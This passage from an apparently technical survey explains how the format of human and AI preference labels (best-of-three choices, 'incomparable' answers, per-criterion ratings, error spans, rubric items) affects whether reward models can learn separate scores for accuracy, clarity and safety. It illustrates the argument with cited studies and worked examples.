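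MODPO can add information because its reward models can learn from data outside the comparisons, such as ratings of single responses or someone else's safety labels. However, the policy it trains on the estimated gaps represents only their weighted total. Using $\gamma$ as an input adds no new labels, but it is the only change here that keeps the verdicts separate inside the trained model. Jang and colleagues could read a separate preference for each criterion from their generator, with accuracy similar to that of models trained on one criterion each. This has not yet been shown for language models.

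## Comparisons that allow more than two answers

Labels for each criterion cost more than overall comparisons, so a developer may prefer to keep asking for one overall verdict and change only the form of the question. A judge could choose the best of three responses instead of the better of two, or could say that two responses are equal or can't be compared. Both changes provide information that pairwise preferences lack, but neither identifies the criteria behind the verdict.

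### Choosing the best of three

The Bradley-Terry model extends to three responses if the chance of choosing each one is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Adding a third response then never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing the other two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gerard Debreu gave a counterexample in 1960. Suppose half of travelers prefer a blue bus to a red one, and two companies run equally popular red buses. If the property held, each of the three buses would get a third of the travelers, so two thirds would ride a red bus although only half prefer red.

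Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a model without this property, the correlated probit. Each response $i$ has a utility $X_i$ that varies from one judgment to the next, and the judge picks the response with the highest utility. The utilities follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far each utility varies and which ones rise and fall together. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the win rate of $i$ over $j$ is

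$$P(X_i > X_j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}}}\right)$$

The covariance appears only in the denominator, so a change in the means can offset a change in the covariance. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise win rates. Choices don't depend on the level or unit of the utilities, so a convention can fix both. With three responses, that still leaves four unknowns and only three win rates to determine them.

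The clearest case is the one where all the means are equal. Every pair then splits 50-50 whatever the covariance. Choices among three responses do depend on it. Let each utility have a variance of 1, let the first two have a correlation of $c$, and let the third vary independently of both. The judge then picks the third response with probability

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)$$

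If the first two always rise and fall together ($c = 1$), they are effectively one option offered twice, and the third wins half the time. If all three are independent ($c = 0$), the third wins a third of the time. If the first rises whenever the second falls ($c = -1$), the third has to beat whichever is higher, and it wins a quarter of the time.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that data on triples determine the means and the covariance in general. They first work out how often each of the six possible rankings of three responses occurs. Response $j$ beats $k$ either when $j$ is the best of the three or when the order is $i$, $j$, $k$, so

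$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is best of the three})$$

Subtracting the average of the three utilities from each one turns every judgment into a point in a plane. Three lines divide this plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The pairwise win rates determine how far the center of the distribution lies from each line, and the share of judgments in each slice determines the angles between the lines. Together, these distances and angles determine the means and the covariance. With more than three responses, the proof links triples of responses through the pairs they share.

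The formula for the rankings uses both pairwise win rates and best-of-three choices. With three responses, best-of-three choices alone give only two independent numbers, but there are four unknowns. The developer therefore needs either full rankings of three or both kinds of comparison on the same responses. Even then, the data determine the covariance only in relative terms. Three independent responses and three responses with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair produce identical choices, because a shift common to all three never changes which one is best.

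### From correlation to criteria

Shared criteria are one reason utilities would be correlated. Responses A, B and C again score (3,2,1), (2,1,3) and (1,3,2) on accuracy, clarity and safety, and a new response D has A's scores but different wording. Suppose the judge's weights on the three criteria vary independently between judgments, following normal distributions with the same mean and spread. The average totals are equal, so every pair splits 50-50. But A and D always have the same total, so B wins half the time when the judge chooses among A, B and D.

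When the judge chooses among A, B and C, each wins a third of the time. Three responses with independent utilities would win at the same rates. The choices among A, B and C can therefore fail to reveal three criteria that conflict on every pair, and the correlation shows up only when D is added.

Even a complete covariance matrix does not identify the criteria behind it, because other scores combined with other weights can explain it equally well, as with several judges. Two responses may also be correlated because they share a tone that some judges like or come from the same model.

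### Tests on food, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices. They gave each model a user's ranking of four items and had it predict the user's preference between two others. When the utilities had equal means and were strongly correlated, a single-score model and a probit trained on pairs both got 50% right, which is chance. A probit trained on best-of-three choices got 79%.

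The gains on real data were much smaller. The table gives the median percentage of correct predictions on sushi rankings and on joke and film ratings. The film results come from the versions of the two film datasets limited to the most-rated films.

| Dataset | Single score | Probit from pairs | Probit from best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Netflix | 61 | 56 | 61 |
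| MovieLens | 59 | 55 | 59 |

The probit did better with best-of-three data than with pairs on every dataset, as expected from the theorem. When trained on pairs, it did worse than the single score because it has to estimate correlations that pairs do not determine. In the simulations, the pair-trained probit estimated correlations where there were none, and its results depended on the starting values. Even with best-of-three data, the probit beat the single score only on sushi. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that items in these datasets differ so much in average popularity that correlations add little.

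The correlations look sensible. *Spider-Man* and its sequel had a correlation of 0.56, and *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* had one of −0.41. A reader can guess that the negative correlation has to do with a taste for critically acclaimed films, but only from already knowing the films.

None of the tests used responses from language models, and the sample sizes in the theory would be hard to reach with such responses. The number of rankings needed grows with the square of the number of responses. By the paper's lower bound, each pair of responses has to appear together in about 300 rankings before any method can guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error below 0.0125 in every entry of the covariance matrix. Each response is usually compared only once, so a developer would have to compute means and covariances from features of the text, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues did in some of the film tests.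 Their theorem doesn't cover that case.

### One choice from each user

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about users who each make a single choice. It assumes that responses have known features and that each user's score for a response is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that vary across the population in an unknown way.

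Suppose the only feature is formality, and three responses have values of 1, 0 and −1. Half the users give formality a weight of 2 and the other half −2. For any two responses, the two groups' preferences cancel and choices split 50-50, as they would if nobody cared about formality. When users choose among all three, however, the middle response wins only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if nobody cared. In general, pairwise data cannot distinguish two equal-sized groups with exactly opposite weights from users who don't care, however many users take part.

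A theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics shows that one choice among three options per user is enough to recover the distribution of weights, if the number of users is unlimited. The theorem requires that the features vary freely in every direction around zero, that the responses a user sees not depend on that user's tastes, and that the distribution not have extremely heavy tails. Pairwise comparisons can also recover a user's weights, but only if each user makes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features. Either way, the weights can be interpreted only in terms of the known features. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates the result to a general point about voting, that the outcome depends on what voters are asked as well as on how their votes are counted.

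To test the idea, Chidambaram and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on simulated choices between phrases that describe a personality. They created three types of user, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, keeps several policies. It estimates how likely each user is to belong to each type, retrains every policy with the users weighted by those estimates, and repeats. The table shows the percentage of held-out preferences predicted correctly for each type.

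| Training | Type 1 (30% of users) | Type 2 (opposite of 1, 30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate DPO policies, types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Choices among three phrases helped both of the opposed user types and slightly hurt the third. Accuracy stayed far below that of the policies trained with known types, though those policies also had more data. A choice among three also ranks one phrase above two others, so some of the gain may come from the extra information per user rather than from the effect in the theorem. The simulated users followed the assumed model exactly. The types differed in taste, so the experiment doesn't show how one judge handles several criteria.

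### What a forced choice hides

The other way to change the question is to keep two responses and allow more answers. Christiano and colleagues already let contractors answer "equal" or "cannot compare", but they split the preference evenly between clips marked as equal and discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare.

When the interface allows only two answers, a judge without a preference still has to pick one. Saravanan and colleagues assume that such a judge tosses a fair coin, and they work out how many of these judges a win rate can hide. A 70% win rate for the first response could mean that every judge had a preference, or that 40% preferred the first response and the other 60% tossed a coin. If the interface lets judges decline to choose, the developer can read the share without a preference directly from the answers.

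However, estimating this share well for a single pair takes many answers. Under Saravanan and colleagues' bound, 185 answers are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Their option to decline also puts ties, refusals and pairs that a judge finds impossible to compare in one category. The difference matters for separate criteria because a judge might decline when two responses are equal on everything, or when one is far more accurate and the other far safer.

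### A model with four answers

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat a judgment that two responses are incomparable as evidence that criteria conflict. Their judge can answer that the first response is better, that the second is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable. The judge does not identify which criteria conflict.

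Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each response one utility per criterion. Let $\delta_k$ be the first response's utility on criterion $k$ minus the second's, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average of these gaps. Each answer gets a score $h$, and its probability is proportional to $e^h$:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac12 \sum_k \delta_k, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac12 \sum_k \delta_k, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha$$

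$$h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$$

The square root measures how much the gaps differ across criteria, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the judge reacts to that variation. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the judge answers "equal" or "incomparable" in general. With one criterion and only the first two answers, the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

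The next table shows the predicted percentages for two criteria, accuracy and safety, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Gaps on accuracy and safety | First | Second | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 27.6 | 10.2 | 45.5 | 16.7 |
| 2 and −1 | 21.0 | 7.7 | 34.6 | 36.7 |
| 10 and −10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
| 10 and −1 | 63.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 34.5 |

The first two rows have the same total gap of 1, so the odds between "first" and "second" are the same in both. The conflict in the second row appears only in the fourth answer, which becomes more than twice as likely. In the last row the criteria also conflict, but the model predicts that the judge will usually accept a small loss of safety for a large gain in accuracy.

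Drago and colleagues wanted the model's most likely answer to be a clear preference when one response is far better on every criterion, "equal" when there are no gaps, and "incomparable" when large gaps point in opposite directions. With two or three criteria, some values of $\gamma$ achieve this and also make a clear preference more likely than "incomparable" whenever one response is better on every criterion. With four or more criteria, no value of $\gamma$ does both. This is because the square root measures how unequal the gaps are, and gaps can be very unequal even when they all have the same sign.

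### Why the loss cannot be convex

Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a bad solution. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the gap between the scores. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model that meets their requirements at the extremes can have a convex loss for all four answers.

In their own model, the trouble comes from the answer "incomparable". Suppose a judge gives this answer. With the same constants as before, gaps of (3,−3) and (−3,3) on accuracy and safety each give it a probability of 64%, for a loss of 0.45. Their midpoint, (0,0), gives it a probability of 17%, for a loss of 1.74. The loss is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so it isn't convex. This happens because the judge's answer implies that the criteria conflict but doesn't indicate which response won on which criterion,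 so two opposite explanations fit well and their average fits badly.

Training can therefore stop at a suboptimal solution. Drago and colleagues give an error bound for such solutions. It includes a term proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers, and more data of the same kind does not reduce that term. For two criteria, they describe a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems. Whether an efficient procedure exists for three or more criteria is an open question.

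### What four answers recover

Even the best fit would leave some of the scores undetermined. The predictions depend only on the sum of the gaps and their spread around the average, so any change to the scores that preserves both leaves the predictions the same. Drago and colleagues' identifiability theorem describes these changes exactly when utilities are linear in known features and the number of criteria is known.

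Ordinary comparisons already identify the sum of the criteria, up to the usual constant, so the new information from the fourth answer is about the conflict.

With two criteria, the data determine both scores except for which is which and how large the conflict is. This is an improvement over two heads trained on overall comparisons, which can divide the total in any way. But the unknown size of the conflict can affect whether a response counts as better or worse on a criterion. Gaps of 2 and 1 with $\gamma = 0.5$ give the same predictions as gaps of 3.5 and −0.5 with $\gamma = 0.125$. In the first case the response is better on both criteria, and in the second it is worse on one. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know how sensitive the judge is to conflict. The developer could then identify the accuracy score from one pair where the criteria conflict, given a reliable judgment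 of which response is more accurate.

With three or more criteria, the scores can also rotate around the line where all criteria are equal, or reflect across it. For A, B and C, a 30-degree rotation gives the following.

| Response | True accuracy, clarity, safety | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 3.15, 1.42, 1.42 |
| B | 2, 1, 3 | 1.42, 1.42, 3.15 |
| C | 1, 3, 2 | 1.42, 3.15, 1.42 |

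Every total is still 6, and the spread of the gaps between any two responses is unchanged, so both sets of scores predict the same probabilities for all four answers. But A beats B on clarity only in the first set. The first rotated score equals 0.91 times accuracy plus 0.33 times clarity minus 0.24 times safety. A developer who mistook this score for accuracy and trained a policy on it alone would be rewarding the policy for being less safe.

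The scores can still be used for some purposes. A policy trained on their equally weighted sum is the same before and after rotation, and Drago and colleagues show that weights close enough to equal still lead to policies that are Pareto optimal under the true scores. For three criteria and more unequal weights, the researchers prove only approximate Pareto optimality. These guarantees help a developer who wants a reasonable compromise, but they don't provide a separate safety score.

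The theorem also requires the pairs to contain at least $k(k+1)/2$ different feature gaps, where $k$ is the number of features. A network that computes 4,096 features per response would need about 8.4 million gaps, six times the number of comparisons Meta collected for *Llama 2*.

### The GridWorld illustration

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that moves around a grid of 25 cells. The three criteria are reaching a target in one corner, reaching the top row, and staying away from two obstacles. A simulated judge gave 5,000 four-way answers about pairs of 20-step paths, and the model learned a reward for each cell on each criterion from them. They repeated the experiment ten times.

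With only the first two criteria, the model recovered the reward for the target almost exactly and the reward for the top row up to a constant. With all three, the rewards showed the kind of mixing that rotation produces. Part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two rewards, and the "top row" reward became positive at the target, which is in the bottom row.

The test conditions were very favorable. The judge followed the model exactly, the researchers set $\gamma$ to its true value, and each feature was the number of visits to one cell. They identified each learned reward by matching it to the true rewards, which a developer would not have. The test therefore illustrates the theorem but gives no evidence that people use "incomparable" as the model assumes. Drago and colleagues leave tests with misspecified or irrational judges to future work.

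### The work for judges

Choosing the best of three responses requires 50% more reading than choosing between two. Some developers already collect more than a best-of-three choice. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings that each contained several rankings of three, but they split them into pairs, and a loss that scores each pair separately cannot use the connections between the pairs. Keeping the rankings whole would require no extra work from the judges, although applying the covariance theorem would still require many judgments of the same responses.

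Judges don't have to read more when they have four answers to choose from, but they do have to distinguish a close call from a conflict between criteria, and the developer has to tell them which criteria to consider. Research on consumer choice gives some support for offering "incomparable" as an answer. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted, and others in which people who were allowed to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. They also cite a finding that people defer more when the options are about equally attractive, so judges may confuse "equal" with "incomparable". A judge might also choose "incomparable" because the question is unclear or because they lack the knowledge to answer it, and the model would treat this as a conflict between criteria.

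Research on language models has made the most progress with ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow them, and Drago and colleagues describe other work in which a version of DPO adapted to ties could train on tied pairs without the loss of quality they cause in ordinary DPO. A tie means that the gap in total score is small, so it still gives information about only one score. The answer "incomparable" does give information about conflict, but researchers have so far tested it only on the grid, with a simulated judge. It remains unknown how often people would call two chatbot responses incomparable, whether they would do so mainly when accuracy and safety conflict, and whether a reward model with thousands of features could learn two usable scores from their answers.

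## Labels for each criterion

When a judge calls two responses incomparable, we learn that the criteria conflict, but not which response is better on each criterion. The direct way to find out is to ask about each criterion separately, although judges may not be able to ignore the other criteria when they answer.

Developers use four main label formats. The table shows what each could record about responses A and B, whose true safety scores in the earlier example were 1 and 3.

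| Format | What one label says | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on one criterion | A is less safe than B | One more question per pair for each criterion | Omits the level and size of the difference |
| Rating on one criterion | A's safety is 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 | A written scale and several judges per response | Judges apply different standards, and many responses tie |
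| Error marked in a passage | A's second sentence gives a dangerous instruction | Minutes of close reading per answer | Judges disagree about where an error begins and ends |
| Yes-or-no item in a rubric | A warns about the risk: no | Someone has to write the items, and a model can then check them | Misses whatever the items leave out |

### Two comparisons of the same pair

In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues collected comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness for the same pairs of answers. Bai and colleagues had gathered their two kinds of comparison from different conversations, so a developer could not see where the criteria conflicted. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a sibling project, adds that asking about each criterion separately spares workers from having to resolve the tension between the two.

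PKU-SafeRLHF has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference records. About 28 full-time workers labeled it with help from AI systems, at an estimated $8 to $9 an hour. They marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and sorted unsafe answers into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. For the preference records, they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They also made overall comparisons, in which they weighed the two criteria against each other.

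Models trained on the separate labels improved more. They beat their starting models on helpfulness in 87% to 88% of comparisons, compared with 81% to 84% for models trained on overall labels. On harmlessness, they did so in 87% to 94%, compared with 86% to 89%. But Ji and colleagues also changed the training algorithm. They used ordinary reinforcement learning for the overall labels and, for the separate labels, a method that treats safety as a constraint. The gain may therefore have come from the labels, the algorithm or both.

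### Ratings by people and by GPT-4

Ratings record a level as well as an order, but one person's 3 may be another's 4. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) collected ratings of 37,000 responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with one annotator per response. For its successor, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used at least three annotators per response and added two more when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. About 1,000 people in the United States took part. The team discarded roughly half the annotations and kept 21,362 responses, two for each prompt.

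The next table gives agreement between annotators as weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The measure penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. The last column gives each criterion's correlation with helpfulness in the final data.

| Criterion | Kappa, first attempts | Kappa, improved process | Kappa, final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
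|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Most of the improvement came from clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping only the three annotators who agreed most. Even so, annotators agreed well only on helpfulness and correctness, which are nearly the same criterion in these data, and agreed less on the criteria that differ from helpfulness. Coherence is a special case, because the average response scored 3.64 out of 4 and there was little variation for annotators to agree on.

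In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters. For each of 63,967 prompts, they collected four responses from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 a written standard for each score, showed it all four responses at once and required it to give reasons. This produced over a million ratings, about ten times as many as in HelpSteer2.

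Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against people's only on overall comparisons. On 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Random answers would agree 33% of the time, since ties were allowed. These figures suggest that GPT-4 is about as good as one more human judge of overall quality, but they don't show whether its honesty rating measures honesty.

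The team also tested whether asking GPT-4 to rate four criteria gives a better overall score than asking it for one overall rating. A reward model trained on the average of the four ratings predicted human choices 71.0% of the time across four datasets, compared with 69.9% for a model trained on the overall rating. About three-quarters of the gain came from one dataset. The rating procedure may also explain the difference, because GPT-4 rated the four responses together when it used separate criteria but one at a time when it gave overall ratings. Whatever caused the gain, averaging the ratings before training discards the information needed for separate reward signals.

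### Why highly correlated ratings are hard to learn apart

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so correctness leaves 11% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained. In the original HelpSteer, the correlation was 0.85 and 27% was unexplained. Suppose a developer trains a correctness head on the HelpSteer2 ratings and it learns to predict helpfulness instead. Its average squared error on correctness could be as low as 0.18, compared with 1.61 for a head that gives every response the same score, so it would score very well on held-out ratings despite having learned the wrong criterion.

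The examples that could expose the mistake are rare. Excluding ties, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness disagree on 3% of HelpSteer pairs. At that rate, HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs would include at most about 320 of these disagreements, and probably fewer because the two scores are more correlated there.

Labeling errors can easily outnumber the pairs on which two criteria truly disagree. If the criteria disagree on 3% of pairs and each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the labels will disagree on about 12% of pairs. About 77% of those disagreements will be errors, so a head that learns from them will mostly fit noise.

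High correlation does much less harm to a combined score. Wang and colleagues combined their reward model's outputs as 0.65 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times correctness plus 0.45 times coherence, which they found best at separating good from bad responses on RewardBench. Judging by the spread of the ratings, swapping the helpfulness and correctness weights would typically change a response's total by about 0.06 points relative to other responses, while the totals have a standard deviation of about 2. A developer can therefore get a good total without knowing whether the helpfulness and correctness outputs each measure their own criterion.

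### The halo effect

Some of the correlation between labels reflects a real relationship between the criteria. A false date makes an answer both less correct and less helpful, so accurate ratings on the two criteria should be correlated. Labels can also be correlated because their definitions overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, and Ji and colleagues observed that finer categories overlapped more.

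Judges can also add correlation between criteria that is not in the responses. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, and Nisbett and Wilson later defined it as the influence of an overall impression on judgments of individual qualities, even when there is enough evidence to judge each quality independently. A reader who likes an answer may rate it highly for accuracy without checking the facts.

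Suppose a judge moves every rating halfway toward the response's average score. A response with true scores of (4, 4, 1) on accuracy, clarity and safety averages 3, so the judge rates it (3.5, 3.5, 2). A response with true scores of (1, 1, 2) gets about (1.2, 1.2, 1.7). The first response is less safe, but the judge gives it the higher safety rating, so the ratings favor it on all three criteria and no longer show the conflict between them.

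A safety head trained on this judge's ratings would learn two-thirds of the true safety score plus one-sixth each of accuracy and clarity. More ratings from the same judge would only make it learn that mixture more precisely. The distortion also raises the correlations between ratings. Suppose accuracy and clarity have equal variances and a true correlation of 0.3. If the judge moves the two ratings halfway toward their average, their correlation rises to 0.76. A developer who knew the strength of this effect could reverse it, but they couldn't work it out from the ratings alone, since a stronger true correlation would look the same.

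The figures for HelpSteer2 suggest that its annotators added some correlation between helpfulness and correctness. If we treat kappa as a correlation between two annotators, the standard formula for averaging predicts that the averages of two separate panels of three would correlate at about 0.92 on either criterion. If mistakes on the two criteria were unrelated, the correlation between the criteria could not be higher than that, even if the criteria were identical. The published figure is 0.94. (If it comes from individual ratings instead of averages, the limit would be only 0.79.) The margin is small and the calculation is rough, but the effect of the team's final filter supports the same conclusion. Removing prompts on which annotators disagreed about helpfulness by more than 2 points raised kappa by 0.08 for both helpfulness and correctness, but by only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.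 Annotators who disagreed about helpfulness therefore tended to disagree about correctness too.

Mistakes shared across criteria can come from an oversight rather than a halo effect. An annotator who overlooks a false date will rate the answer too highly on both criteria, which is reasonable given what they noticed. An experiment can distinguish the two explanations by holding the rated quality fixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes such a test for AI judges. The model rates one attribute of an asset, first without further information and then after reading a positive or negative description of an unrelated attribute. A shift in the direction of the description indicates a halo effect. For responses, a developer could improve only the prose and check whether the accuracy rating rises.

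Another option is to correlate one judge's accuracy ratings with a different judge's clarity ratings, so that one person's mistakes cannot raise both. This does not remove mistakes that most judges share, such as trusting long answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, with a coefficient of 0.09, while the coefficient for information density was only 0.01. Lists and headings were associated with higher perceived helpfulness (0.07), and refusal language with lower perceived helpfulness (−0.05) and creativity (−0.06). These associations are small, and a longer answer may really contain more information, but a factuality rating may still partly measure length.

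### Pairs that differ on one criterion

If two responses are identical except for one corrected date, any judge who values accuracy should prefer the corrected one. That response is more accurate and equally clear and safe, so even an overall comparison works as an accuracy label. The editor already knows which version is correct, so a developer may not need a judge. The same pair also trains the clarity and safety heads to score both responses equally.

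An accuracy head needs pairs in which a fact is corrected, so that it learns to reward accuracy, and pairs in which only the prose improves, so that it learns to ignore the quality of the prose. With three criteria, a developer therefore needs at least three kinds of edit. Some criteria cannot be isolated by editing. For example, correcting a fact usually also makes an answer more helpful, as HelpSteer2 defines helpfulness.

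For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark the errors in an answer and then rewrite it to remove them. When all the marked errors were of one type, the original and the rewrite form a pair that differs mainly on one criterion. The task took about six minutes per question, which seems to include the rewriting, compared with about 15 minutes to write a full answer from scratch in earlier work. Language models can write such pairs much more cheaply, but Eldagla and colleagues found that what a model learns from the pairs can depend on which model wrote them.

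A less exact approach is to vary the responses so that more of them score high on one criterion and low on another. Wang and colleagues generated some HelpSteer2 responses by giving random target ratings to a model that accepts them as input, so that it might write something long but simple, or short but complex. Cui and colleagues chose several models of different sizes from the same family, so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad answers. These steps add little labeling work, since the judges rate the responses as usual.

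The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators were less influenced by length. But the prompts, the models and the typical response length had also changed, so the lower correlation could reflect different responses, better judging or both.

### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Most comparisons between ratings and preferences use a different dataset for each, so a difference in results could come from the prompts or the quality of the labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this problem by collecting preferences on the HelpSteer2 responses. Annotators first rated both responses on the five criteria, then stated which was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but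 could not declare a tie.

Kappa for the raw preferences was 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after the team kept the three most similar answers for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and then dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. The 0.88 applies only to these clearer cases, and the discarded pairs may include many in which the criteria conflicted.

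The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Annotators gave both in one sitting, so some of that correlation may come from a wish to be consistent. But the preferences also recorded differences too small for the five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". With $\Delta r$ for the difference in scores, the losses are

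$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta r)$$

The margin loss pushes the gap to exceed $m$. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

| Labels and training | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
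|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

Training on ratings worked about as well as training on preferences once the loss made good use of preference strength. With 2,985 test pairs, sampling error alone is about half a point, so most of the gaps are too small to interpret. The best result came from using both, which fits the finding that each format records something the other misses. Written justifications did not help, since a model trained to write one before its verdict scored 88.1%, while a similar model trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0%.

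*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly small gain from adding quality levels to comparisons. Labeling the responses in preference pairs as "good", "normal" or "bad" raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes.

Both studies measure how well one overall score predicts an overall verdict. By that standard, ratings on five criteria have no advantage over ratings on helpfulness alone, and a developer who only wants a good total has little reason to pay for them. The benchmarks do not test whether the five scores measure five different things, which is the reason to collect separate ratings in the first place. (ArmoRM and SMORM, two other reward models, use ratings of this kind to train several heads.)

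### Marking the passage

A rating applies to the whole response, even when the fault lies in one sentence. Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark the exact words that contained an error and to name its type. The types were (1) irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, (2) false or unverifiable statements, and (3) missing information. Workers marked one answer for each of about 3,350 questions, and each question came with reference passages they could use to check the facts.

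Workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended in the 300 answers that two of them marked, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement and whether part of a sentence was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one reward model to score each part of a sentence for relevance, another to score each sentence for factual accuracy, and a third to score the whole answer for completeness. They report that workers agreed more on each type of error than on pairwise comparisons, because the definitions were more concrete.

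During reinforcement learning, each reward model gives its score at the end of the passage it judges. If an answer contains a correct date in one sentence and a false claim in the next, the penalty comes at the end of the second sentence. DPO would apply the same factor to every token in the answer. A separate experiment on toxic text used only one criterion, so it isolated the effect of where the scores were placed. Scoring after each sentence reduced the average worst-case toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the policy received one score for the whole text.

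On the question-answering task, training with the three reward models together led to fewer errors of every type than training on overall preferences. Changing the models' weights changed the policy's behavior, as a developer would want from separate signals. However, the reward models also competed with each other, so there was still a trade-off between them.

Labeling one question took about six minutes and cost $1.65 in either format, but workers giving preferences compared four answers in all six possible pairs, while workers marking errors covered only one answer. Marking errors also works best when the criteria amount to a list of faults. It is harder to point to the words that make an answer not creative enough.

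The instructions also create a gap in the labels, because workers checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. A sentence that was both irrelevant and false therefore has no label for the factual error. If a developer treated the missing label as "no factual error", the accuracy model would learn to score some false statements as accurate, and relevance and accuracy would appear to conflict more than they do.

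### Yes-or-no items

A rubric divides a criterion into smaller questions. A judge might check whether an answer warns about the risk, gives the correct dose and tells the reader when to call a doctor, instead of rating its safety from 0 to 4. Specific questions make the judge's overall impression of the answer less likely to affect the labels, and a language model can check many items cheaply. The effort shifts to writing good items, which may have to differ for every prompt.

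*RLBFF* (2025) takes existing human-written comments on responses from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Feedback dataset and converts them into principles that a response either fulfills or does not. Passages of text serve as evidence for each verdict. Each label concerns one principle, so the verdicts stay separate in the training data. The team also built PrincipleBench, a human-labeled benchmark that tests whether a reward model follows a specific principle rather than a general idea of quality.

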